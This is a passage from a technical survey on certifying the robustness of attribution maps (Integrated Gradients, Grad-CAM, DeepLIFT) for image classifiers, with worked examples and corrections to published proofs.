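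ERIG's measured advantage over Integrated Gradients is large, but its size depends on the measure. Myana and colleagues randomly perturbed each of 100 ImageNet photographs 50 times, by up to 0.1 per value. On a ResNet-101, the largest change in the map was 0.69 for Integrated Gradients and 0.000086 for ERIG, which is about 8,000 times smaller. On a measure that divides the change by the size of the map, ERIG's result was 28 times smaller. Most of the 8,000-fold difference therefore seems to come from ERIG's much smaller scores, though a 28-fold improvement is still substantial.

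### Splitting the path

The gradient intervals that Wicker and colleagues compute would give a certificate for the original map without requiring smoothness. The calculation cuts the path into segments. A perturbation δ moves the point at fraction t by tδ, so a box that contains a segment plus a margin of t times the perturbation radius contains every point the segment can reach. An interval calculation through the network's forward and backward passes then bounds the gradient in each box. Averaging the lower and upper limits over the segments bounds the average gradient, and multiplying by the possible values of x_i − x′_i bounds the score.

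The two-neuron network shows the gain from splitting. With a white baseline of (1, 1), the input (0.5, 0.8) has the map (−1.5, −0.2). The scores are negative because the logit drops from 4 at the baseline to 2.3 at the input, mostly because of x₁. Each coordinate may again change by up to 0.1.

| Segments | Average slope of the second neuron | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | −1.8 to −0.4 | −0.6 to −0.1 |
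| 5 | 0.8 to 1 | −1.8 to −1.04 | −0.36 to −0.1 |
| No limit | 0.91 to 1 | −1.8 to −1.13 | −0.33 to −0.1 |

With a single box, the second neuron is unstable and the two scores overlap. With five boxes, the neuron is provably on in the first four, and x₁ provably keeps the larger effect. At the same radius, the attack to (0.4, 0.9) reverses the ranking in both the gradient map and the Integrated Gradients map with a black baseline. The white baseline helps because the path starts far from the border and reaches it only near the end.

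If the network has no bias terms and the baseline is black, splitting has no benefit beyond covering the path itself. At fraction t of the path, the margin and every neuron's input are both scaled by t, so the same neurons are unstable along the whole path.

Software approximates Integrated Gradients by averaging gradients at sampled points along the path. Certifying this average is simpler than certifying the exact integral, because the boxes need to surround only the sampled points, not the stretches between them. Computing Wicker and colleagues' intervals takes about four forward passes per point, so a map with 200 points would take about 800, which is feasible.

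Loose bounds are the harder problem. The last boxes have nearly the full radius, so their gradient bounds are about as wide as those for the plain gradient map, and the earlier boxes can contain many unstable neurons. Wicker and colleagues needed special training to get useful intervals even on small networks. For Integrated Gradients, that training would probably have to cover the whole path, including the nearly black images close to the baseline, which a classifier never needs to handle.

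Wicker and colleagues mention that Integrated Gradients relies on the input gradient, but their certificates cover only the gradient itself. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) also gives interval rules for both the forward and backward passes. As of December 2026, a search found no publication or experiment that sums such intervals along a path.

### The uniform-smoothing theorem

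Wang and Kong tried to certify an average of the map instead. Their smoothed map h(x) is the mean of the attribution map g over points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r around the image. They used Integrated Gradients in their experiments, but the theorem covers any attribution method whose maps have a Euclidean length of at most M. For a perturbed image x̃ at a distance of up to ε, they conclude that the cosine similarity between h(x) and h(x̃) is at least

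$$T = \frac{\lVert h(x)\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h(x)\rVert^2 + M^2 V_U^2/V_S^2}}.$$

V_S is the volume of one ball, and V_U is the volume that lies in exactly one of the two balls around x and x̃. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ε = 0.5, the reported values of T are between 0.26 and 0.30 for smoothing radii from 0.5 to 3.5. On MNIST at the same ε, they range from 0.30 to 0.64, and are highest for networks trained to have stable maps. Anani and colleagues count the result among the existing certificates.

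A small example contradicts it. Let f(z) = |z − 1|, which two ReLU neurons can compute, with one input z, baseline 0 and r = 0.5. By completeness, the Integrated Gradients score is f(z) − f(0) = |z − 1| − 1, which equals z − 2 for z above 1. Averaging a linear function over a symmetric interval gives its value at the center, so the smoothed score is −0.1 at z = 1.9 and +0.1 at z = 2.1. These scores have opposite signs, so their cosine similarity is −1.

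The theorem gives a stronger guarantee than that. The balls here are the intervals from 1.4 to 2.4 and from 1.6 to 2.6, each of length 1. The parts outside their overlap have a total length of 0.4. The largest absolute score in either interval, M, is 0.6, so T is 0.1 divided by the square root of 0.1² + 0.24², which is 0.385. A larger M would lower T but could not make it negative.

### Where the proof goes wrong

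The proof begins correctly. Points that lie in both balls contribute equally to both averages, so only the remaining points can make h(x̃) differ from h(x). The distance between the two averages is therefore at most MV_U/V_S.

Wang and Kong then look for the direction in which a shift of this length lowers the cosine most. Let c be the length of h(x), a the length of the shift, and θ the angle between them. Their derivative is correct and simplifies to −a² sin θ (a + c cos θ), divided by a positive number. It is zero when cos θ = −a/c, but they conclude that cos θ = 0, meaning that the worst shift is at right angles to the original map. When a is smaller than c, a shift with cos θ = −a/c, which points partly against the map, lowers the cosine more. For example, if c is 1 and a is 0.6, the cosine is 0.86 for the right-angled shift and 0.80 for this one. If a is larger than c, a shift directly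 opposite to the map reverses it and the cosine is −1, as in the example.

The theorem and its proof in Appendix A assume only that the attribution method is bounded, so they allow negative scores, which Integrated Gradients often produces. Later in the appendix, when comparing their result with another smoothing method, Wang and Kong remark that they consider only cosines between 0 and 1. Maps without negative scores always satisfy that condition, but the theorem fails even for them. Consider a method that gives two pixels the scores (1, 0) at points that lie only in the ball around x, (0, 1) at points that lie only in the ball around x̃, and (0, 0) where the balls overlap. The smoothed maps point along different axes, so their cosine is 0, which is below the theorem's lower bound T of 1/√5, or about 0.45.

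The ImageNet figures also show the problem. In 150,528 dimensions, two balls of radius 3.5 with centres 0.5 apart share practically no volume. The two smoothed maps are therefore averages over different points, and knowing one doesn't limit the direction of the other. So a guaranteed cosine of 0.30 can't follow, whatever the network.

### What does follow

If the shift is shorter than the smoothed map, the correct worst case gives a valid bound:

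$$\cos\big(h(x), h(\tilde x)\big) \ge \sqrt{1 - q^2}, \qquad q = \frac{M\,V_U}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,V_S} < 1.$$

If q is above 1, the argument gives no bound better than −1. Since T equals 1/√(1 + q²), a reported T can be converted into the valid bound √(2 − 1/T²), but only when T is at least 0.71. Every value that Wang and Kong report for fixed radii is below 0.71, so none of them gives a certificate. The correction is much smaller for high thresholds. A correctly calculated T of 0.9 still guarantees a cosine of 0.87, and a T of 0.8 guarantees 0.66.

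Some of the reported values are also too high for their own formula. The average of maps with length at most M can't be longer than M. On MNIST with r = 3.5 and ε = 0.5, the balls share less than 5% of their volume, so T can't exceed about 0.46. Wang and Kong report 0.51 to 0.64, so the M in their calculation must have been smaller than the length of the longest map. They describe Integrated Gradients as well bounded because of completeness, which may be the source of the error. Completeness limits the sum of the scores but not the length of the map, because large positive and negative scores can cancel, as they do for the absolute difference near (1, 1). Rescaling every noisy map to length 1 before averaging would avoid the problem, since M would then be 1.

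To support the theorem, Wang and Kong attacked each image 20 times, which gave 200,000 attacked images for each setting. No cosine fell below the bound. However, the attacks aimed to displace the top-scoring pixels, not to lower the cosine, and Wang and Kong ran none on ImageNet because they considered them too computationally demanding. A better attack might not have found a violation either, because the smoothed maps of the tested networks may be that stable, but that would be a finding about those networks and images. The formula uses only the length of the smoothed map, M and the two volumes, and the one-input example shows that a map with the same values of these can reverse completely. Computing T for a new image therefore doesn't show whether its map is stable or can reverse.

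A valid certificate of this type needs much more noise than Wang and Kong used. Because ‖h(x)‖ is at most M, the condition q < 1 requires the two balls to share more than half their volume. For a 224-by-224 colour image and ε = 0.5, the radius must be at least 144, which means noise with a standard deviation of about 0.37 on every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 3.5, the largest radius in Wang and Kong's fixed-radius tests, no input change longer than about 0.012 could be certified. Even these figures assume that all the noisy maps agree, but Integrated Gradients maps at the input did not agree in Anani and colleagues' tests.

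## What has been proven for Grad-CAM?

Gu and colleagues listed Grad-CAM among the methods they had not certified, but their theorem covers it on any network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, such as a ResNet. For networks with more layers after the feature maps, such as VGG, a search found no published deterministic certificate as of December 2026. An interval bound for these networks is easy to write down, but it can become too loose to guarantee anything.

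### How Grad-CAM weights the feature maps

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted heatmaps like those of class activation mapping without rebuilding the network. On ImageNet, swapping VGG-16's fully connected layers for pooling, as class activation mapping requires, raised the classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM leaves the network alone and takes its weights from the gradient. Write A^k_ij for the value of feature map k at position (i, j) in the last convolutional layer, Z for the number of positions, and y^c for the logit of class c. Then

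$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average of the logit's derivatives over all the map's positions. A final ReLU sets the heatmap to zero at positions that count against the class. Removing the ReLU raised the error in locating the labelled object from 59.7% to 75.0%.

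Selvaraju and colleagues described Grad-CAM maps as robust to adversarial images based on experiments, but a later attack by Repetto and colleagues changed the maps.

### Where the class activation certificate carries over

If the feature maps go straight into average pooling and one linear layer, the logit is

$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} + b^c.$$

The derivative of the logit with respect to any value in feature map k is w_k^c/Z, at every position and for every image. The average of these derivatives is also w_k^c/Z, so the Grad-CAM map is the class activation map divided by Z, with negative scores set to zero. Neither operation reverses the order of two positions. The limits that Gu and colleagues compute for the class activation map therefore also certify the top k of the Grad-CAM map, under three conditions.

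For a top-k certificate for a class activation map to carry over to Grad-CAM, the k-th score has to stay positive. Suppose a map has the scores 3, −1 and −2, and a verifier bounds each to within 0.2. This certifies the top two positions, but Grad-CAM sets negative scores to zero, giving 3, 0 and 0. Second place is then a tie, which software may break by array order. The certificate carries over if the smallest lower bound among the top k is above zero. In the earlier four-position map, B never falls below 3.4 at the small radius, so that certificate passes.

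The explained class also has to stay fixed, as it does for class activation maps.

Finally, the gradient has to be that of a logit and not of a probability. The probability p_c of class c depends on all the logits, and its derivative with respect to any value in feature map k is

$$\frac{p_c}{Z}\sum_j p_j\,(w_k^c - w_k^j).$$

The probabilities in this sum change with the image, so the weights do too. With only two classes, the sum has a single term, a positive number times the fixed difference w_k^1 − w_k^2. The certificate then works again, with these differences as the weights.

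*DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) points out a drawback of using the logit. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so someone can train a model to produce misleading maps without affecting its decisions. The simplest version needs no training, because adding the same number v_k to every class's weight for feature map k leaves every probability unchanged but adds v_k A^k to every class activation map. A certificate for the altered network would still be valid, because it limits only the effect of changes to the image. Adding v_k doesn't change a map of the difference between two chosen logits, and the same proof certifies that map because its weights are also fixed.

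The standard versions of ResNet, DenseNet, Inception, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet qualify if the map comes from the last feature maps before pooling. MobileNetV3 does not, because it has a hidden layer after the pooling. ConvNeXt has a normalisation layer there, and VGG and AlexNet have several fully connected layers, so they do not qualify either.

The small traffic-sign network that Gu and colleagues tested also qualifies, so their certified radius for the "no entry" sign holds for its Grad-CAM map, provided that the 15 lower bounds are positive. The theorem also holds for a ResNet-50, but the verifier still has to bound the last feature maps, and known bounds are very loose at that depth. For a fixed class, any instability in such a network's Grad-CAM map comes from the feature maps, because the weights are constant.

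### When the weights change with the image

Now suppose that a hidden layer sits between the feature maps and the logit. Neuron m of that layer receives the input h_m, a weighted sum of all the feature values plus a constant, and contributes c_m ReLU(h_m) to the logit. Write V̄_mk for the average of neuron m's weights over the positions of feature map k, and s_m for its slope, which is 1 or 0. Then

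$$\alpha_k = \sum_m c_m\, s_m\, \bar V_{mk}.$$

Each time a neuron switches, the weights jump. A score in the map is now a sum of products in which both factors are uncertain. If the weight lies between α_k^L and α_k^U, and the feature value, which is never negative after a ReLU, lies between A^L and A^U, the sum before the final ReLU lies between

$$\sum_k \min\{\alpha_k^L A^{k,L}_{ij},\;\alpha_k^L A^{k,U}_{ij}\} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_k \max\{\alpha_k^U A^{k,L}_{ij},\;\alpha_k^U A^{k,U}_{ij}\}.$$

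This is the same rule that Wicker and colleagues use in their backward pass, where they compare products of endpoints, but it is shorter here because the sign of one factor is known.

A small example has two feature maps and two positions, p and q. The first map has the values 4 at p and 1 at q, and the second has 1 and 3. With F₁ and F₂ for the sums of the two maps, the logit is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2F_1 + F_2 - 13) + \mathrm{ReLU}(12.5 - F_1 - 2F_2).$$

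At the original image, F₁ is 5 and F₂ is 4, so the first neuron is on and the second is off. The weights are 2 and 1, and the Grad-CAM scores are 9 at p and 5 at q. The table gives the limits when a verifier has bounded every feature value to within 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2.

| Quantity | Within 0.05 | Within 0.1 | Within 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable neurons | none | the second | both |
| Weight of map 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 | −1 to 2 |
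| Weight of map 2 | 1 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 1 |
| Score at p | 8.85 to 9.15 | 2.8 to 9.3 | 0 to 9.6 |
| Score at q | 4.85 to 5.15 | 0 to 5.3 | 0 to 5.6 |
| p minus q, before the final ReLU | 3.7 to 4.3 | 0.6 to 8.6 | −5.8 to 11.6 |

At 0.05 the weights are fixed and p provably stays on top. At 0.1 the ranges for the two scores overlap, because the calculation allows the weights to differ between p and q, although Grad-CAM uses the same weights everywhere. Bounding the difference between the scores avoids this. Map 1 is higher at p than at q by 2.8 to 3.2, and map 2 is lower at p by 1.8 to 2.2, so the difference is at least 1 × 2.8 − 1 × 2.2 = 0.6. The score at p is at least 2.8, so the final ReLU leaves it unchanged and can't create a tie, and p is certified to stay on top.

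Another way to recover the certificate is to treat the second neuron's on and off states as separate cases. When the neuron is off, the weights are 2 and 1. When it is on, they are 1 and −1, so p scores at least 2.8 and q scores below zero. The weights are constant within each case, so the class activation theorem applies, and p scores higher than q in both. As with gradient maps, this works only when few neurons are unstable.

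At 0.2 the bound cannot prove that any position outranks another, because both weight intervals contain zero and so every score's interval does too. Knowing the feature values exactly would not help. The same happens in any network where every neuron of one hidden layer after the feature maps is unstable, since the intervals then allow all of those neurons to be off, which makes the gradient zero.

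The refusal may well be right in this case. If the first map falls to 3.8 and 0.8 and the second to 0.85 and 2.85, the first neuron switches off and the second switches on. The weights become −1 and −2, both scores are negative, and the Grad-CAM map is blank, though the logit is still positive. Whether a small change to the image can produce exactly these feature values depends on the layers before them.

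### Why only the last layers need a backward bound

For the full input gradient, a verifier has to propagate bounds backwards through every layer. For Grad-CAM, it only has to go back as far as the chosen feature maps. VGG-16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs, but only 8,192 of them come after the last convolutional layer, in two fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons each. When Grad-CAM uses that convolutional layer, the slopes of the other ReLUs aren't used to compute its weights.

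The averaging in Grad-CAM's formula also tightens the bounds if the verifier does it early. Suppose an unstable neuron has weights 0.3 and −0.2 at the two positions of a feature map. Bounding the gradient at each position and then averaging gives an interval of −0.1 to 0.15. Averaging the weights first gives 0.05, so the interval is 0 to 0.05, a fifth as wide. The positive and negative weights partly cancel because the same neuron switches both on or off.

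Grad-CAM adds up the gradient over all positions, which removes another obstacle in VGG, where a max-pooling layer sits between the last feature maps and the fully connected layers. Wicker and colleagues excluded pooling from their method because it does not suit backward bounds. Max-pooling takes the largest value in each block of four, and the gradient goes entirely to that value, so it jumps to another position when a different value becomes the largest. The total for each block is the same whichever value is largest, so this jump does not affect Grad-CAM's weights.

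The forward bounds remain the bottleneck. They must pass through all 13 convolutional layers, and if they are very wide by the time they reach the fully connected layers, nearly every neuron there will be unstable. Similarly loose bounds already stopped Wicker and colleagues on VGG-16. Tighter verifiers might do better, but I found no published experiment that tries them on these weights.

### Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM

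Layer-CAM, a popular variant of Grad-CAM, weights each position by the gradient there, with negative values set to zero. On a network that ends in pooling and one linear layer, this gives the class activation map without the feature maps whose class weights are negative, so the certificate still holds with those maps removed. On VGG, Layer-CAM is harder to bound than Grad-CAM. It doesn't average the gradients over positions, so the weights change when a different position becomes the maximum in the max-pooling layer, and these changes don't cancel.

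Grad-CAM++ also discards negative gradients, but divides each remaining one by a term that depends on the feature map. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, count it among the gradient-based methods that are only partly stable under small perturbations. On a network that ends in pooling and one linear layer, its weights still change with the image, but they are easy to bound. For a positive class weight w_k, the standard formula there reduces to

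$$\frac{w_k}{2 + w_k F_k}$$

times a positive factor that all the feature maps share, where F_k is now the average of feature map k. Limits on F_k give limits on the weight. For example, if w_k is 2 and F_k lies between 1 and 1.2, the weight lies between 0.45 and 0.5. Its sign is known, so the product bound stays fairly tight. This would be a deterministic certificate for Grad-CAM++ on a ResNet, subject to the same loose forward limits, although the search found no publication that states one.

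### Nearby proofs, and vision transformers

The published certificates for Grad-CAM and its variants are the smoothed ones by Anani and colleagues, which hold with a stated confidence for an averaged, sparsified map. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes close to a deterministic result but doesn't give one. It certifies that some circuits, which are smaller parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour, are robust on traffic signs. It then uses Grad-CAM to compare the full network, a certified circuit and a circuit found by sampling, on an image and an attacked copy. The proof covers what the circuit computes but not the heatmaps, which are illustrations.

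Vision transformers need a different argument. They cut the image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B/16 has 196 patch tokens and an extra class token, and Anani and colleagues arrange the patch tokens in a 14-by-14 grid to use as feature maps. The standard model computes its logits from the class token alone, so at the output of the last block the derivative with respect to every patch token is zero, and Grad-CAM would be blank. The map must therefore come from an earlier point in the network, so the backward bound has to pass through at least one attention layer. No such proof was found as of December 2026.

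Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, instead certify attention. They add Gaussian noise to the image, remove it with a diffusion model, pass the result to the transformer and average over many repetitions. Their theorem guarantees that a chosen share of the top-k tokens stays in the top k for Euclidean changes up to a radius that grows with the noise. The proof uses the same kind of Rényi argument as the certificate by Liu and colleagues. For ℓ∞ changes, Hu and colleagues include a factor for the number of input values, d, that Liu and colleagues' formula lacks. In Hu and colleagues' formula the noise variance grows by a factor of d, so the radius shrinks by √d, not by d as they write. For a 224-by-224 colour image, √d is 388.

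Their experiments use Grad-CAM only as an uncertified baseline. On ImageNet with a standard vision transformer under attack, Grad-CAM's heatmaps agreed with human-drawn object outlines on 69% of pixels, and those of the smoothed method on 76%. The attack could change every pixel value by up to 8/255, which was also the standard deviation of the smoothing noise. Changing every value by that much gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 388 standard deviations, while a certificate estimated from samples covers at most a few. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the 76%, which was measured against one attack.

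## What has been proven for DeepLIFT?

A search found no published robustness certificate for DeepLIFT as of December 2026, and a proposition about its stability, published in February 2026, has a faulty proof. A certificate for DeepLIFT is still easier to derive than one for the gradient map. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM weights can jump when a neuron switches on or off, because a ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1. DeepLIFT replaces that slope with an average slope measured from the baseline, which usually changes gradually under DeepLIFT's main rule.

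### The Rescale rule

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network twice, once on the image and once on the baseline. Suppose a ReLU receives the input z on the image and z⁰ on the baseline. Their Rescale rule gives it the multiplier

$$m(z) = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z^0)}{z - z^0},$$

which is the change in output divided by the change in input. The multipliers of successive layers combine in one backward pass, just as derivatives do, and a linear layer simply contributes its weights. The score of pixel i is its total multiplier times x_i − x′_i. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that this is the same as ordinary backpropagation with m in place of each ReLU's slope. Researchers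 still build on the rule, for example in *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), a method for explaining vision models.

For a neuron whose baseline input is 1, the two slopes compare as follows.

| Input z | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rescale multiplier | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT partly to avoid sudden jumps in attribution scores. They trained a network to detect short motifs in simulated DNA sequences and compared each motif's score with how well the motif matched the known pattern. Gradient × input scores rose suddenly at a certain match strength, while DeepLIFT scores rose more gradually.

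### How fast the multiplier can change

The multiplier is the slope of the line joining the points on the ReLU's graph at z⁰ and z. Because the graph only bends upwards, this slope never falls as z rises. If z lies between l and u, the multiplier therefore lies between m(l) and m(u).

When the baseline input z⁰ is positive, the multiplier m is 1 for every positive z and z⁰/(z⁰ − z) for every negative z. When z⁰ is negative, m is 0 for every negative z and z/(z + |z⁰|) for every positive z. In both cases m changes fastest near z = 0, at a rate of at most 1/|z⁰|. It jumps only if z⁰ is exactly 0, because it then equals the ReLU's gradient, which jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0.

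A Rescale map is built from sums and products of these multipliers, so in a network of linear layers and ReLUs it is continuous as long as no neuron has a baseline input of zero.

Shrikumar and colleagues give an example with the baseline on the kink, although they use it to make a different point. The function is min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), and the baseline (0, 0) gives the ReLU an input of 0, where its kink is. The Rescale map jumps from (1.00, 0) at the input (1.00, 1.01) to (0, 1.00) at (1.01, 1.00). With the baseline (0.5, 0), the maps at these inputs are (0.01, 0.99) and (0, 1.00), so the jump is gone.

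Networks without bias terms are the worst case, as they are for Integrated Gradients. With a black baseline, every neuron's baseline input is at the kink of its activation function, and Rescale reduces to gradient × input, as Ancona and colleagues proved. Even in networks with bias terms, a neuron with a baseline input of 0.01 can have a multiplier that changes at a rate of up to 100. In convolutional networks, a uniform baseline gives all the neurons in a feature map the same baseline input, except near the edges, so there are far fewer values to keep away from zero than there are neurons.

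The continuity argument fails for max-pooling, because Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to propagate scores through a maximum other than by using its gradient, which can jump. Continuity also doesn't rule out large changes, since small changes in many neurons can add up. The attack by Repetto and colleagues changed DeepLIFT maps considerably on a ResNet-50, which has both a max-pooling layer and thousands of neurons.

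### An interval bound for the Rescale map

The multiplier's range at each neuron is enough to build a certificate. This uses the same forward and backward interval passes that bound an ordinary gradient, as in Wicker and colleagues' method or *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), except that each ReLU's interval in the backward pass runs from m(l) to m(u), where l and u are the bounds on its input. The only extra computation is one ordinary run on the baseline. The last step is to multiply by the possible values of x_i − x′_i, as for Integrated Gradients.

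This bound is a derivation from the rule's definition, and the search found no published version of it.

In the two-neuron network, with the white baseline (1, 1) and changes of up to 0.1 around (0.5, 0.8), the second neuron is unstable, but its baseline input is 1, so its multiplier lies between 0.91 and 1. This interval alone gives the score limits that the split-path calculation for Integrated Gradients reaches only with infinitely many segments, and x₁ provably keeps the larger effect.

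The advantage shrinks when the forward limits are loose. If a verifier can only bound that neuron's input between −50 and 50, the multiplier's interval is 0.02 to 1, which is hardly narrower than the gradient's. Deep networks produce limits this loose. At very small radii, the gradient is easier to bound than the multiplier. For example, a neuron whose input stays between −0.5 and −0.4 has a gradient of exactly 0, while its multiplier varies from 0.67 to 0.71.

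Computing the multiplier's range from the endpoints of the input interval also depends on the activation function being convex or concave throughout, as softplus is and tanh is not. With a baseline input of 0, tanh has the multiplier tanh(z)/z, which is 0.76 at both −1 and 1 but approaches 1 near 0, so a verifier that checked only the endpoints would report a false upper bound.

### Where DeepLIFT equals Integrated Gradients

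The limits match in the two-neuron network because a first-layer neuron's average slope along the straight path from the baseline equals its Rescale multiplier. The neuron's input is a linear function of the image, so it changes at a constant rate from z⁰ to z along the path. Its average slope is therefore its total change in output divided by its total change in input, which is how Rescale defines the multiplier. If the network has only one hidden layer, the Integrated Gradients and Rescale maps are identical, so a certificate for one also holds for the other.

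*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves the identity for a single layer and calls Rescale "layerwise Integrated Gradients". *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) also contains a proof.

The identity fails in deeper networks because a neuron in a later layer doesn't receive a steadily changing input. Its input can fall and then rise along the path, while Rescale uses only the two ends. An example by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, shows the effect:

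$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),\qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

These networks compute the same function because their inner parts differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both outputs are 0. At (3, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

In g, the input to the outer neuron starts at 0, falls to −0.33 a third of the way along the path, and ends at 1, so the neuron is on for only half the path. Rescale uses only the endpoint values, 0 and 1, so it gives the neuron a multiplier of 1 and produces the map (2, −1). In f, the outer neuron's input rises steadily from −1 to 1, so the neuron's multiplier is 0.5 and the Rescale map matches the Integrated Gradients map.

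Ancona and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule usually agree closely on networks ranging from small digit classifiers to Inception V3. The exception was a recurrent network whose gates multiply one signal by another, where the Rescale scores may not even add up to the change in output. Close agreement on test images wouldn't make a certificate for one method apply to the other, because it doesn't limit how far the maps can differ on an image an attacker chooses.

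### One function, two certificates

Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT because it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. This dependence on implementation affects robustness certificates as well as the scores.

| | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale map at (3, 1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Proven range for x₁, changes up to 0.1 | 1.29 to 1.69 | 1.90 to 2.10 |
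| Proven range for x₂, changes up to 0.1 | −0.60 to −0.40 | −1.10 to −0.90 |
| Rescale map at (3, 1.99) | (0.03, −0.02) | (2, −1.99) |
| Rescale map at (3, 2.01) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Both sets of ranges around (3, 1) are sound, but they don't overlap. Near (3, 2), a useful certificate is possible for f but not for g. The outer neuron of g has a baseline input of 0, so g's map jumps when x₂ passes 2. In f that neuron has a baseline input of −1, and f's map changes smoothly.

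A DeepLIFT certificate therefore applies only to the network as written. This could matter if a verifier rewrites the network before analysing it, for example by expressing max-pooling through ReLUs. The rewritten network makes the same predictions, but its Rescale map may differ from the one the user's software computes.

### The RevealCancel rule

Shrikumar and colleagues also proposed a rule that separates the influences pushing a neuron's input up from those pushing it down. Write Δ⁺ for the total upward change from the baseline and Δ⁻ for the total downward change. RevealCancel credits the upward change with

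$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(z^0+\Delta^+) - f(z^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(z^0+\Delta^-+\Delta^+) - f(z^0+\Delta^-)\big],$$

where f is the activation function. This is the average effect of adding Δ⁺ before and after Δ⁻. The downward change gets the corresponding average, and each is divided by its own size to give a separate multiplier.

When a network outputs the smaller of its two inputs, RevealCancel attributes half of the output to each input. The map is therefore (0.5, 0.5) at both (1.00, 1.01) and (1.01, 1.00), without the jump that occurs under Rescale. According to *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018), version 0.6.6 of the DeepLIFT software used RevealCancel on fully connected layers and Rescale on convolutional layers by default.

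But RevealCancel has its own discontinuity, even when no baseline input is near zero. A hidden neuron passes its whole change to either the Δ⁺ or the Δ⁻ of the next neuron, depending on the sign of that change. If the upward and downward influences on the hidden neuron almost cancel, a tiny perturbation can flip that sign.

For example, let h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 5), let the output be ReLU(h − 1 + x₃ − x₄), and let the baseline be all zeros, so that the two neurons' baseline inputs are 5 and 4. Take x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 6. At x₁ = 1.01, h is slightly above its baseline value, so its change joins the upward group with a multiplier of 0.5, and x₁ has a score of 0.51. At x₁ = 0.99, h is slightly below its baseline value, so its change joins the downward group with a multiplier of 0.75, and x₁ has a score of 0.74. The score of x₂ moves from −0.50 to −0.75. The output is 0 at both points, and neither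 neuron switches on or off between them.

When a neuron's total change is zero, Shrikumar and colleagues split its influence equally between the two groups. This sets a value halfway between the multipliers on either side of the jump but does not remove the jump. An interval bound for RevealCancel would have to allow either multiplier wherever the sign of a hidden neuron's change is uncertain.

### A published proposition

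Sengupta and colleagues state that DeepLIFT is stable under small perturbations away from the points where neurons switch, meaning that the map changes by at most a constant times the size of the perturbation, at least close to the input. They argue in their proof that, while no neuron switches, the map equals M(x − x′) for a fixed matrix M, so a perturbation δ would change it by Mδ.

But M can change even when no neuron switches on or off. The neuron in the first table, with a baseline input of 1, is off at inputs of −0.5 and −0.4, but its Rescale multiplier is 0.67 at −0.5 and 0.71 at −0.4. The proof would be correct for a plain gradient, which is constant as long as no neuron switches.

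The error can be large. Let the network be ReLU(a − b + 1) with baseline (0, 0), so the neuron's baseline input is again 1. At (8.5, 10) the neuron is off and the Rescale map is (5.67, −6.67). Raising a to 8.6 leaves the neuron off and changes the map to (6.14, −7.14). According to the proof, the map can change by at most 0.067 in Euclidean length. It changes by 0.67, ten times as much, because a small change in the multiplier scales two large contributions that nearly cancel. A certified radius computed from M would therefore be invalid.

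The proposition is still true for Rescale because the multiplier changes at a limited rate. It could also be stronger. In a network of linear layers and ReLUs, the map stays stable even where neurons switch, provided the neurons' baseline inputs aren't zero. The proposition is false for RevealCancel, which the proof also names. The four-input example has a jump at x₁ = 1, where no neuron is near its switching point.

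### DeepSHAP and the missing experiments

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that averaging over several baselines is sometimes best, and for DNA they used shuffled copies of the original sequence as baselines. DeepSHAP makes averaging over baselines the standard procedure. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which describes software for several attribution methods, presents DeepSHAP as extending DeepLIFT from one baseline to a distribution of baselines.

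Averaging over baselines should make a certificate easier to obtain. If one baseline out of 100 puts a neuron on its kink, any jump this causes is divided by 100 in the averaged map. Averaging the interval limits for each baseline gives limits for the averaged map. All baselines can share one forward interval pass, which depends only on the image, but each needs its own backward pass.

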